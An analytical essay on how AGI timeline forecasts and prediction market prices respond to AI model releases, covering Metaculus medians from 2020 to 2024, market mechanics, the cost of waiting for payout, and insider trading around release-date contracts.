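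Results from a larger panel show that forecasts can change a lot even when their average changes little. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, participants rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

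Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both surveys, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. New participants cannot explain the rise, because the comparison excludes them. But several major models came out in the nine months between the surveys, and the comparison cannot show which of them, if any, caused it.

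The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes forecasts by named people, with their reasons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Some of the reasons for the change concerned new models. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the score he thought an AI would need on a test of how long a coding task it can complete. Other reasons concerned measurement, including a new version of that test.

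Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the same forecasters' timelines were only slightly shorter by August. The larger change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now expected AI to replace human AI researchers at some point in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had previously given this only a 50% chance before 2029. The main trigger was an estimate by METR, which measures AI abilities, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. A study limited to release days could miss this revision or credit it to the nearest model. The forecasters are few and already held short timelines, so their revisions are weak evidence of how other people reacted. But the revisions were not caused by new forecasters joining the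 group.

### Entrants as a source of information

Composition effects make changes of belief harder to measure. Whether they also make the forecast worse depends on what the new forecasters know, and the evidence is mixed.

In Clements' data from the Survey of Professional Forecasters for 1991 to 2014, new members gave less accurate probability forecasts of inflation than established ones, especially if one assumes that newcomers take time to learn. There was little difference for economic growth. The inflation forecasts may have been weaker because newcomers were not used to spreading probability over a range of outcomes, which Metaculus' date questions also require. However, the survey's newcomers are professional economists, and an average of only 1.4 joined the panel of about 39 each quarter, a much slower rate than 60 people in a few days.

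Rethink Priorities, a research organization, used records from Metaculus and the site PredictionBook and found that overconfidence was very common among newer or less dedicated forecasters. On a date question, overconfidence means putting too much probability on too few years, which gives a group of entrants more influence on the combined median. In the April 2022 example, entrants who put all their probability between the start of 2032 and the start of 2036 would have brought the combined median to early 2034 instead of August 2035, although their own median would have been the same.

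The suspicion that newcomers mostly copy existing forecasts has less support. *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* found little sign that forecasters herd around the existing median on yes-or-no questions, or that herding grows with the number of forecasters. Adding forecasters should therefore keep improving accuracy, at least somewhat. The test covered ordinary questions, so its findings may not apply when many people arrive at once after reading the same alarming post.

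Different groups of forecasters give different dates. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median date for advanced AI was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. The XPT question was harder than Metaculus's question on weak AGI but easier than its question on general AI, which had medians of 2028 and 2040 at the end of October 2022. Both XPT groups thus gave a later date for an easier task than Metaculus users gave for the harder one. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts put an 80% chance on AGI before 2100, with a median of 2050 if it happens. That implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050, while the Metaculus median for general AI was 2032. LEAP defined AGI by professional work and cost, so the definition accounts for some of the gap. Still, if a modest number of forecasters from one of these groups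 joined another, the median could move by years.

Track records are not enough to decide whether to trust new entrants or veteran forecasters about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared XPT participants' accuracy on short-run questions with their views on long-term risks and found correlations close to zero.

People with shorter timelines have recently forecast AI progress more accurately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. If the people who join after a release resemble AI experts more than they resemble good generalists, they may improve the forecast. However, AI Impacts argues in *Selection bias from optimistic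 experts* that people who are optimistic about AI progress are more likely to enter the field, so its experts probably expect human-level AI too early, perhaps by decades. The same selection bias could affect people who join a forecasting question because a new model excites them.

News also affects how many people forecast. If 60 people spend an hour on an old question because of a new model, that is some evidence that the model is remarkable. It is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because a frightening essay can attract as many people as a technical advance. It is also one-sided, since people who find the model unremarkable have little reason to open an AGI question and enter a late date. In a real-money market, those people could profit by betting against an excited crowd, which is one argument for Halperin's view that new and old traders are equally informative there. On Metaculus,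 forecasting would earn them points instead of money.

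## How market prices respond to a release

Traders who bet against an excited crowd can keep prices sensible only if the market attracts enough money and pays out soon enough. AGI contracts attract little money and take a long time to pay out. Most of the dramatic price moves reported in the news after a release are in more heavily traded contracts on other questions.

### How a trade moves a price

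Manifold uses an automated market maker, a program that always offers to sell Yes or No shares at a price it calculates from a formula. In the simplest version, the program holds a pool of both kinds of share. The price of Yes is the number of No shares divided by the total number of shares, and every trade must leave the product of the Yes and No share counts unchanged.

A pool of 100 Yes and 100 No shares gives a price of 50%. If a trader spends 50 mana (Manifold's play money) on Yes, the program adds 50 Yes and 50 No shares to the pool, which then holds 150 of each. It then gives the trader Yes shares until the product of the two share counts returns to 10,000, which happens when 66.7 Yes shares remain. The trader receives the other 83.3, and the price rises to 150/216.7, or 69%. With 1,000 shares of each kind in the pool, the same purchase would raise the price only to 52%. Manifold's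 actual formula has an extra parameter that lets a market open at a price other than 50%, but the price in a small pool is just as easy to move. One user can shift a small market by ten or twenty points, and the price stays there until somebody bets the other way.

Polymarket and Kalshi use an order book, a list of traders' offers to buy and sell. Suppose the best offer to buy Yes is 14 cents, and sellers offer 200 shares at 16 cents, 300 at 18, 500 at 22 and more at 26. The midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, which sites often display as the price, is 15 cents. A trader who buys 1,000 shares pays $196 and uses up the three cheapest offers, which raises the midpoint to 20 cents. The price can also move without any trade, because sellers may cancel their offers at 16 to 22 cents after a surprising announcement.

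Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 is thin in this sense. In June 2026, Struct showed 504 traders, $78,000 in total volume and $9,139 in liquidity, a measure of the money behind open offers. That money is spread across both sides of the market and a range of prices, so a buyer with a few thousand dollars could probably buy up most of the offers to sell. Prediction markets as a whole were trading about $2 billion a week in 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (商傳媒, 2026).

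Trading volume can be a misleading guide to how firm a price is, because it adds up every past trade. In June 2026, Polymarket traders were betting on whether Google would have the best AI model at the end of the month. One snapshot on Struct showed a 6% chance and $928,000 of past trading. A later one showed 13% and $942,000, so the implied chance had roughly doubled after only about $14,000 of new trading.

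Wealthier traders also have more influence on the price. Wolfers and Zitzewitz showed that, under one common assumption about risk, the price equals the average of traders' beliefs weighted by their budgets (explained in Maresca, 2026, *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*). If nine traders with $100 each believe 20%, and a tenth with $900 believes 60%, the price is 40%, although the median belief is 20%. A release that attracts one wealthy optimist can therefore move a market price more than it would move a Metaculus median.

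### The cost of tied-up money

Other traders can correct a price that one person has pushed too far, but on a long-dated contract they may have to wait years for their profit. Money in the contract can't earn a return elsewhere in the meantime.

Suppose a trader puts the chance of AGI within three years at 50%, can earn 5% a year elsewhere, and cares only about the average payoff. The trader expects a Yes share to pay 50 cents on average, but only after three years, so the most they will pay today is 50/1.05³, or 43 cents. The same limit applies to a No share, which costs 43 cents when Yes costs 57, because the two together cost a dollar. The trader therefore buys neither while the price of Yes is between 43 and 57 cents.

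The range of prices at which a trader has no reason to trade is about 14 cents wide whatever the trader believes, so opinions can change a lot without moving the price. At a price of 50 cents, buying Yes makes sense only for people who believe the chance is above 58%, and buying No only for those who believe it is below 42%. The release of a new model could raise every trader's estimate from 43% to 57% without giving any of them a reason to trade.

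At low prices, the wait discourages skeptics more than believers. If Yes costs 10 cents, No costs 90 cents and pays at most a dollar. That is an 11% return over three years, compared with 16% from the alternative. Even a trader who is certain that AGI will not arrive in time has no reason to buy No until Yes costs more than about 14 cents. But a trader who thinks AGI has a 12% chance of arriving in time can justify buying Yes at 10 cents. At high prices, the wait discourages believers more, so long waits pull prices toward 50%. Maresca credits the economist Werner Antweiler with the model behind this argument.

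AGI contracts have a further imbalance because Yes can pay out early. Holders of Yes would collect soon after OpenAI announced AGI, even if that happened next year, but holders of No can't collect until the deadline. This gives skeptics another reason not to buy No and probably makes distant AGI contracts somewhat overpriced.

Markets on other topics show how a long wait for payout affects prices. Page and Clemen studied more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an early prediction market, and found that prices were fairly accurate near the payout date but too close to 50% when the event was far off. In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) show that a price below a dollar need not reflect doubt. Their example is a Polymarket No share on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, which cost about 96 cents for months. A buyer at that price earned about 4.2%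 for tying up money for most of a year. The paper estimates that traders in nearly certain Polymarket contracts demanded an average return of 3% to 7% a year, depending on the method. Correcting for that return removed 48% to 88% of the tendency for prices of distant contracts to look too close to 50%.

Long waits for payout may distort prices less than the Intrade data suggest. Maresca ran simulated markets with language models as traders, giving them the same information whether the market paid out after four days or after two years. The longer wait biased prices by 0.72 percentage points, compared with 4.7 to 10.9 in Page and Clemen's data. It affected participation much more, with traders putting 75% of their wealth into the four-day markets and 17% into the two-year ones. Language models may trade more rationally than people, but the result suggests that long waits harm markets mainly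 by keeping traders out, leaving those who remain to set the price.

### What interest changes

Both real-money platforms now pay interest on some open positions. Kalshi started in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, a month after the release of GPT-5. Polymarket pays 4% on selected long-dated markets.

In the three-year example, 4% interest would raise the trader's limit from 43 to about 48.5 cents if the price stayed steady until settlement. The range in which no trades happen would shrink to 48.5–51.5 cents, so much smaller changes of opinion would lead to trades. In Maresca's two-year markets, interest raised the share of wealth that traders invested from 17% to 62% and removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. Gebele and Matthes also found that nearly certain contracts trade closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket, as one would expect if interest helps, but the two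 platforms differ in many other ways, including their users and fees.

Interest helps less if a trader has better alternatives. Someone who expects 10% a year from stocks wouldn't trade at prices between 38 and 62 cents without interest, or between 42 and 58 cents with it. The platforms also pay interest on a position's current value rather than its cost. If a trader buys 1,000 shares at 50 cents and the price falls to 25 cents, the trader earns interest on $250, half the original investment.

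In some Polymarket contracts with several possible winners, traders can get money back before the result. If A, B and C are the only candidates, No shares on A and B together must pay at least a dollar, because A and B can't both win. Polymarket lets a trader swap the pair for a dollar and a Yes share on C. A trader who has bet only against an AGI announcement can't make this kind of swap.

### Three kinds of contract

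News reports often don't distinguish between contracts on when a lab will release a model, which company will top a leaderboard, and when AGI will arrive. The trading volumes below, from Struct and Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, show that little of the money is in contracts on AGI.

| Type of contract | Example on Polymarket | What decides it | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
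| Release date | GPT-5 by August 10, 2025 | Whether the public can use the model by then | $3 million |
| Leaderboard | Best AI model at the end of August 2025 | Which company has the highest score when the check takes place | $7.5 million across 12 companies |
| AGI | OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | What OpenAI or its representative announces | $78,000 by June 2026 |

News of a more capable model can lower the price of a release-date contract. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it had slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because of cybersecurity risks. The company reported large advances in coding and cybersecurity, and could not rule out that Astra might find and exploit unknown flaws in several well-defended systems without human help. According to 商傳媒, Polymarket traders put the chance of a release by September 30 at about 78% in July and 72% in mid-August. Other news may have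 contributed to the fall, but it was probably a sign of faster AI progress rather than slower.

### The GPT-5 launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Polymarket had separate contracts for several release deadlines, and the one for August 10 attracted 1,481 traders. The August 5 contract drew $872,000 from 880 traders and the August 15 contract drew $1 million from 1,104, according to Struct.

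*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) noted that Polymarket's market on GPT-5's release date began to rise on August 3, four days before the launch. During launch week, Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* reported a 75% chance of release by August 10. The article attributed the rise to press leaks and to posts and a podcast appearance by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It also mentioned speculation that insiders had made large purchases from new accounts.

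This rise showed that traders had learned about the release date, not that they had learned how good the model was. But information about GPT-5's abilities had also been trickling out for months, as Björkegren pointed out. The Digital Money Box article predicted smoother answers and better code, not a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If traders in AGI markets were paying attention, they had already reacted to some of this information by August 7. An event window that opens on release day would miss that part of the reaction.

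The August 10 contract still traded just below a dollar on Struct when the result was hardly in doubt, with late trades at 99.8 and 99.9 cents. One buyer paid about $1,100 for 1,105 shares to earn roughly a dollar. Gebele and Matthes explain such trades as payment for waiting, since sellers get their money immediately and buyers collect the last fraction of a cent per share when the contract settles.

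In the leaderboard market, OpenAI's odds of having the best model at the end of August fell during or after the GPT-5 launch. On launch day, Fortune (2025) wrote that it would take days or weeks of testing to learn whether GPT-5 had put OpenAI back on top. The traders who sold OpenAI were right, because the market paid out for Google. Accrue lists $1.3 million of trading in the Google contract and $1.7 million in the losing contract for Elon Musk's company xAI.

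In this market, the company with the "best" model was the one whose model had the highest score on Chatbot Arena at noon on August 31. Users of that site choose the better of two anonymous answers, and the site turns their choices into scores. Accrue's copy of the rules specifies the scores with "style control" off, meaning without an adjustment for features such as length and formatting, so a company could lose even if its model led the adjusted ranking. In a tie, the company whose name came first in the alphabet would win.

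In a market on which company will have the top-scoring model, a small difference in quality can move the price a lot. Suppose Google's best model scores 1,460 and traders expect GPT-5 to score 1,470, with a standard deviation of 10 points. OpenAI then has about an 84% chance of leading. If GPT-5 scores 1,455, that chance drops to nearly zero unless the scores change before the deadline. Yet a five-point gap means that users prefer Google's answer in only 50.7% of comparisons.

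The market also measured OpenAI's position relative to other companies, whereas AGI timelines depend on the absolute capabilities of the best systems. If every lab doubled its models' abilities, the ranking might not change, but AGI would probably be closer. A disappointing GPT-5 could still be a reason to expect AGI later, particularly for someone who had expected OpenAI to pull far ahead. But the leaderboard price doesn't measure the size of the disappointment, because the market resolves the same way whether OpenAI's model trails by one point or a hundred.

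### AGI contracts after GPT-5 and in 2026

Recorded prices for AGI contracts moved much less, though these are snapshots taken weeks or months apart. On Kalshi, the chance that OpenAI would achieve AGI before 2030 was 42% in early February 2026, according to Mammoth Times' *The Race to Singularity* (2026). It was 44% in early April on Solflare. During the first quarter, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder moved more than a year earlier because of new models and measurements.

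Kalshi traders may have been less impressed than Kokotajlo, but the small price change is weak evidence of that. The contract depends on an announcement by one company, and a better model from a rival such as Anthropic might not make that announcement more likely. Some traders may also have changed their estimates too little to make a trade worthwhile, even with the interest Kalshi pays. And the price could have jumped after a release in February and fallen back by March, which these two snapshots would not show.

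Polymarket's contract on an OpenAI announcement during 2025 had less than five months left when GPT-5 came out. A trader could consider the model a major advance and still buy No, expecting OpenAI not to make the announcement that year. The cost of waiting for the payout explains little of the price, since at 5% a year it is about two cents on the dollar over five months.

The gap in trading volume between release-date and AGI contracts was just as wide in 2026. Miller's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released the model on April 23, the contract for a release by June 30 rose from around 95% to 100%, and traders exchanged $342,392 in 24 hours. This was more than four times what the contract on AGI before 2027 had attracted in total by June. Even the release-date market was fairly easy to move. Value the Markets' *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation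 and Leaks* described a seven-point jump at 4:17 one afternoon, probably caused by traders who expected a livestream. The article rated the source of the leak that supported the high price as less credible.

Manifold's copies of the Metaculus questions have so few traders that one or two users could cause the entire price change after a release. Even with play money, traders have a reason to avoid long-term markets, because mana in a market on the 2030s can't earn profits in one that closes next week.

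Excitement can inflate prices even in real-money markets. In *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander reviewed bets on a supposed room-temperature superconductor. The odds climbed too high on Manifold, which used play money, but they also reached the 40s to 50s in percent on Polymarket and Kalshi, which used real money. Alexander concluded that too little "smart money" had come in to outweigh people who wanted to bet on an exciting outcome. The superconductor claim could be tested within months, whereas skeptics of an AGI contract may have to wait years to be paid, so they have even less reason to bet against a surge of enthusiasm.

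### Insider trading

The clearest evidence of informed trading around AI releases comes from release-date contracts, where an employee can know the answer in advance. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, citing *Wired*, reports that OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. The financial data company Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 Polymarket accounts, including bets on the release date of GPT-5. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser in 2025, 13 accounts opened and bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date.

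Unusual Whales examined each account's age, trading history and bet sizes, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. These criteria identify behavior typical of insiders, but they could also catch an outsider who opened an account after reading a leak. The same doubt applies to four accounts that made more than $13,000 on the release of GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025. The Information reported that they had bet within the previous week that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13.

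In a related case in May 2026, prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using confidential company data to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, Fortune (2026) reported. The bets were on the year's most searched people, not AI models. Google said the engineer had used a tool available to all employees, according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026), which suggests that many employees at a large company may be able to make such trades. In September, the engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

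Insiders can make a price more accurate. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has defended the incentive for them to "divulge information to the market", though companies and exchanges have since become stricter about insider trading. When insiders trade on a release, part of the price change comes before the public news, so a short event window around the announcement will understate the full change.

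None of these cases involved an AGI contract, but contracts on a company's announcement have the same weakness as release-date contracts. A few OpenAI executives could decide the outcome, and anyone who saw a draft of the statement could trade on it. Their trades would make the price a better forecast of the announcement but add no information about what the model can do. Someone could also manipulate the price without inside knowledge. The open offers totaled only $9,139, so a few thousand dollars might be enough to create a jump that looks like a reaction to a new model.

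## ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 and GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and many people credit the two models with sharply shortening forecasts of the time until AGI. The careers charity 80,000 Hours wrote in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that ChatGPT "caused many people to shorten their estimates". *Big Ideas 2024* (2024), an annual report by the investment firm ARK Invest, uses Metaculus data to chart the expected wait for general AI falling from 80 years to 50, 34, 18 and finally 8. The chart marks the launches of GPT-3, Google's LaMDA 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

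The dated medians only partly fit this account. On both the weak AGI and general AI questions, most of the drop came in the spring and summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The general AI median fell by several more years between October 2022 and the weeks after GPT-4's release, but the surviving figures aren't enough to divide that drop between the two models.

### Medians from 2020 to 2023

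Most of the figures below are medians that people recorded at the time. *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022), a blog post, recorded the median eight times between April and December 2022. The post doesn't name the question, but its dates continue the ones Scott Alexander reported for weak AGI. Epoch AI, a research institute, recorded the general AI median that October for a review of AI timelines. Hadshar recorded both the weak AGI and general AI medians at the end of the month to compare them with forecasts from XPT, a 2022 tournament.

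Two rows have approximate dates. The Decoder's article probably dates from late March or early April 2023. It mentions claims about GPT-4 that Microsoft researchers published on March 22, 2023, and it gives October 2042 as the weak AGI median from about a year earlier, which fits only the period before the median fell sharply in April 2022. The last row comes from *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a forum post probably from around the start of 2024.

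| Date of reading | Weak AGI median | General AI median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – | Greg Colbourn |
| Late 2020 | – | About 2070 | 80,000 Hours |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | Greg Colbourn |
| About the end of March 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| April 12, 2022 | 2036 | – | Leong's 2022 post |
| April 18, 2022 | 2033 | – | Scott Alexander |
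| April 21, 2022 | January 30, 2032 | – | *The end of the world is getting nearer* |
| June 19, 2022 | January 9, 2029 | – | *The end of the world is getting nearer* |
| July 3, 2022 | March 21, 2029 | – | *The end of the world is getting nearer* |
| October 11, 2022 | – | 2039 | Epoch AI |
| October 31, 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| December 9, 2022 | October 30, 2027 | – | *The end of the world is getting nearer* |
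| March 24, 2023 | A little over two years away | About ten years away | Chris_Leong |
| Late March or early April 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| About the start of 2024 | April 14, 2026 | January 26, 2031 | *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* |

### Before ChatGPT

The size of the drop depends heavily on the starting date. The Decoder compared the weak AGI median of January 2026 with the median of 2050 from early 2020 and reported a change of about 25 years. But only about 20 people had forecast on the question in early 2020, and by August of that year the median was already 2032. The drop to January 2026 is six years when measured from August 2020 and 21 years when measured from the October 2021 peak.

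The usual summary of the general AI question has a similar weakness. Sarma and colleagues describe the expected wait falling from 50 years in 2020 to under ten by 2025, but it was already under nine years in spring 2023, so the drop took less than three years, not five. The first part of ARK Invest's line is even less reliable. Metaculus opened the general AI question in late August 2020, about three months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, so nobody could have forecast on it before GPT-3. ARK Invest derived part of its line from forecasts on a weaker benchmark.

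Both medians moved later during 2021. The weak AGI median rose by 15 years between August 2020 and October 2021. In a comment on Chris_Leong's March 2023 post, the writer Gwern noted that the dates in a plot of general AI forecasts drifted later through 2021, then moved sharply earlier from about December. Gwern found this puzzling because research in 2021 had given plenty of evidence that AI keeps improving as models grow, which should have made the dates earlier. The results that might explain a sudden turn, such as Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2, did not come out until 2022.

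A commenter called dsj replied that the data were too noisy to place the turn in a particular month, since some forecasts made in early 2022 gave later dates than some made in late 2021. dsj suggested the cause might be that people were then starting to notice chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps and often reasons better as a result.

The trend may have reversed for reasons unrelated to AI news. The weak AGI question had fewer than 300 forecasters at the time, and on a question of that size the newest 23 or so forecasts carry half of the weight, so a couple of dozen people with earlier dates could have reversed the trend. The median also fell fairly gradually at first, by about five years between October 2021 and the end of March 2022, then by more than ten years in the following weeks, during the influx of forecasters that April.

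The weak AGI median kept falling after the influx, moving three years earlier, to January 2029, between April 21 and June 19, 2022. In May, DeepMind presented Gato, a single model that could play Atari games, caption images and control a robot arm. One XPT team, whose written reasoning Hadshar quotes, thought that Gato and similar general-purpose models had surprised many observers, including the Metaculus community. Gato's range of skills resembles the range required by the weak AGI question, so a strong reaction on that question would make sense.

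The general AI question followed a similar path. The same XPT team wrote that the question's median had dropped by 15 years "in recent months", to 2042, and credited the stream of new models, including DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, another image generator. That implies an earlier median of 2057, which matches The Decoder's figure. By October the median was 2039 or 2040, which put general AI about 17 years away, close to the 18 years on ARK Invest's line. The line's fall from 34 years to 18 therefore seems to reflect a change that happened before ChatGPT.

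### After ChatGPT

On December 9, 2022, nine days after ChatGPT came out, the median forecast for weak AGI was October 30, 2027. *The end of the world is getting nearer* considered whether ChatGPT had moved the median and concluded, "If so, not by much." Hadshar gives the October 31 median only as 2028, so the forecast moved between two and fourteen months earlier over the 39 days that include the release. Even a fourteen-month shift is modest compared with April 2022, when the same median moved about four years earlier in nine days.

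Nine days may have been too short, however, for the median to show what forecasters thought. The question had about 600 forecasters by then and had been gaining roughly 30 a month, so about nine would have joined between the release and December 9. If nobody else had updated, those nine would have held less than a fifth of the weight. The median could have moved more over the following weeks as more people returned to the question.

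The next reading is from March 24, 2023, ten days after GPT-4's release, when Chris_Leong described weak AGI as a little over two years away. The Decoder's more precise figure, January 2026, implies that the median had fallen by about 22 months since December 9. Some of that fall could be a delayed reaction to ChatGPT and some a reaction to GPT-4. Some forecasters had already used GPT-4 before March 14, because the Bing chatbot that Microsoft launched in February 2023 had been running on an early version of it, as Microsoft confirmed on the day of GPT-4's release. If ChatGPT caused all of the 22-month fall and all of the earlier fall of two to fourteen months, it lowered the weak AGI median by at most three years. The median had already fallen by about 14 years between the end of March and the end of October 2022.

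Other groups reacted differently. Samotsvety's timelines shortened between September 2022 and January 2023, though only partly because of new models, and participants in the XPT showed no comparable change. The organizers surveyed XPT participants after the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, and asked again whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. Growth that fast would probably require AI to do much of the world's work. The superforecasters' median probability was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey, while the experts' fell from 16.9% to 10%. This is weak evidence, because far more people answered the second time (58 experts instead of 10), some may have answered before ChatGPT came out, and the survey offered no reward for accuracy. Still, it shows no large increase in either group's forecast.

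The claim about ChatGPT fits AI researchers better than it fits Metaculus, where most of the revision came before ChatGPT's release. Most of the researchers' known revision came between large surveys in 2022 and 2023, when their median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. 80,000 Hours concluded that ChatGPT had surprised the researchers as much as everyone else, but the surveys were a year apart, so GPT-4 and other events in between could also have contributed.

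### After GPT-4

The general AI median in The Decoder's article was October 2031, nearly 26 years earlier than the mid-2057 median of a year before. About 17 years of that shift had happened by October 31, 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the other nine or so happened between then and the weeks after GPT-4's release. Chris_Leong's "about ten" years is the only general AI figure from March 24, and the table doesn't give the median just before GPT-4's release on March 14. GPT-4 could therefore account for anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the nine-year shift.

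The earlier fall looks more important when measured in years, because medians that are decades away move easily. Measuring it against the expected wait gives a different impression.

| | Wait for weak AGI | Wait for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2022 | 20.5 years | 35 years |
| October 31, 2022 | 5 to 6 years | 17 to 18 years |
| About the start of April 2023 | 2.8 years | 8.5 years |

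The forecast wait for general AI halved in the seven months before ChatGPT's release and halved again in the next five. The forecast wait for weak AGI fell by more than two-thirds in the first period and by roughly half in the second. Some of the decline is due to the passing of time, which took five months off every wait in the second period.

The second fall in the general AI median, to October 2031, also required a substantial shift in probability. According to Epoch AI, forecasters in October 2022 gave general AI a 29% chance of arriving by 2030, and their median arrival date was 2039. A straight line between those points gives about a 33% chance of arrival by October 2031. That chance had to rise by about 17 percentage points, to 50%, for the median to move to that date.

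Forecasts on the parity question also suggest that opinion kept changing after October 2022, and a large change on that question can't come from a distant median. The XPT team put the forecast at 60% in 2022, and it was 97.5% by about October 2024. But those two years included many releases besides ChatGPT and GPT-4.

A small number of people could have produced the 17-point shift, because the general AI question had only 314 forecasters in October 2022. The weak AGI question had just over 600 forecasters at the start of 2023 and 747 in The Decoder's article. If 100 of the 747 were new and nobody else updated, the new forecasters held 86% of the weight. They may not have joined because of GPT-4, though. An increase of 100 to 150 people in three months is 33 to 50 a month, close to the average of 37 for 2023 and 2024. The three-month total could still include a short rush in late March.

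Several other events in the same weeks could have changed forecasts. On March 22, Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper arguing that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete AGI. The paper may have affected people who had read only the title of the Metaculus question. Commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Chris_Leong's post, Jonathan Yan asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft had claimed that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. Erich Grunewald replied that the Metaculus question was about four specific tests, including the Atari game.

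Later that month, a widely noticed open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, called on AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Like Yudkowsky's post of April 2022, the letter was mainly about danger and added little evidence about when AGI would arrive, but it could have brought worried readers to the AGI questions. In a YouGov poll in early April, cited in a comment on Chris_Leong's post, 46% of US adults were somewhat or very concerned that AI could end the human race. An event window of two or three weeks after March 14 includes the paper and the letter as well as the release of GPT-4.

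Both medians had changed little by about the start of 2024. The weak AGI median was three months later than in The Decoder's article, and the general AI median was about nine months earlier. Two sources from January 2024 are consistent with that level. ARK Invest gave a figure of eight years on January 3, and AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* listed dates between 2031 and 2038 for human-level AI across several platforms on January 29.

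### Had forecasters anticipated the models?

Some people argue that forecasters should hardly have reacted to ChatGPT and GPT-4, because anyone who had followed GPT-3 should have expected models like them. If forecasters did expect them, a small change in their forecasts after a release is correct and doesn't show that the model was unimportant.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 if a model as good as GPT-4 appears by spring 2023, and a 35% chance if none does. At the start of 2022, the forecaster thinks such a model is 40% likely, so the overall chance of AGI by 2035 is 45%. PaLM and the other results of spring 2022 raise the first estimate to 80% and the overall chance to 55%. When GPT-4 comes out, the overall chance rises to 60%. In an event study, five points would be attributed to GPT-4 and ten to the earlier results, although those results mattered to this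 forecaster only as signs that a model like GPT-4 was coming.

Some XPT participants reasoned like this. One team, writing no later than October 2022, mentioned the "rumored upcoming advances of GPT-4" and thought a machine might pass the tournament's Turing test within a decade if progress continued at its recent rate. ChatGPT was also less new to specialists than to the public, because developers had been using closely related OpenAI models for months.

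There is even some evidence of foresight from long before ChatGPT. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a 2016 survey in which 352 AI experts expected, roughly correctly, that AI would be writing high school history essays by 2023. Only one of the milestones the article checked fell outside the experts' 90% confidence intervals: AI had not yet beaten people at the video game *Angry Birds*. But a second survey, in 2022, ended the author's admiration. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers that year did not expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027, but it could arguably do so by 2023.

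Metaculus users did not foresee how far their own forecasts would move in 2022. In Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first…* (2020), 81 people predicted the AGI date that the site's top forecasters would give that July. When the question closed on April 26, 2022, the median prediction was May 2035, and the middle half of the distribution ran from May 2031 to October 2040. The top forecasters' actual date was June 2030. Part of the miss probably came from old forecasts that people had not updated, since the weak AGI median had already reached early 2032 by the closing date. Even so, people who had fully anticipated the year's progress would have entered earlier dates.

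An anonymous commenter under Chris_Leong's March 2023 post argued that a release can be real news even to people who had already heard about the model. Before the public could try these systems, the commenter said, the excitement about them sounded much like the excitement about cryptocurrency scams or IBM's Watson, an AI system the commenter thought had evidently failed. Only direct use could show that GPT-4 was different, so by this account it made sense to update at the release, when most people first got evidence they could check.

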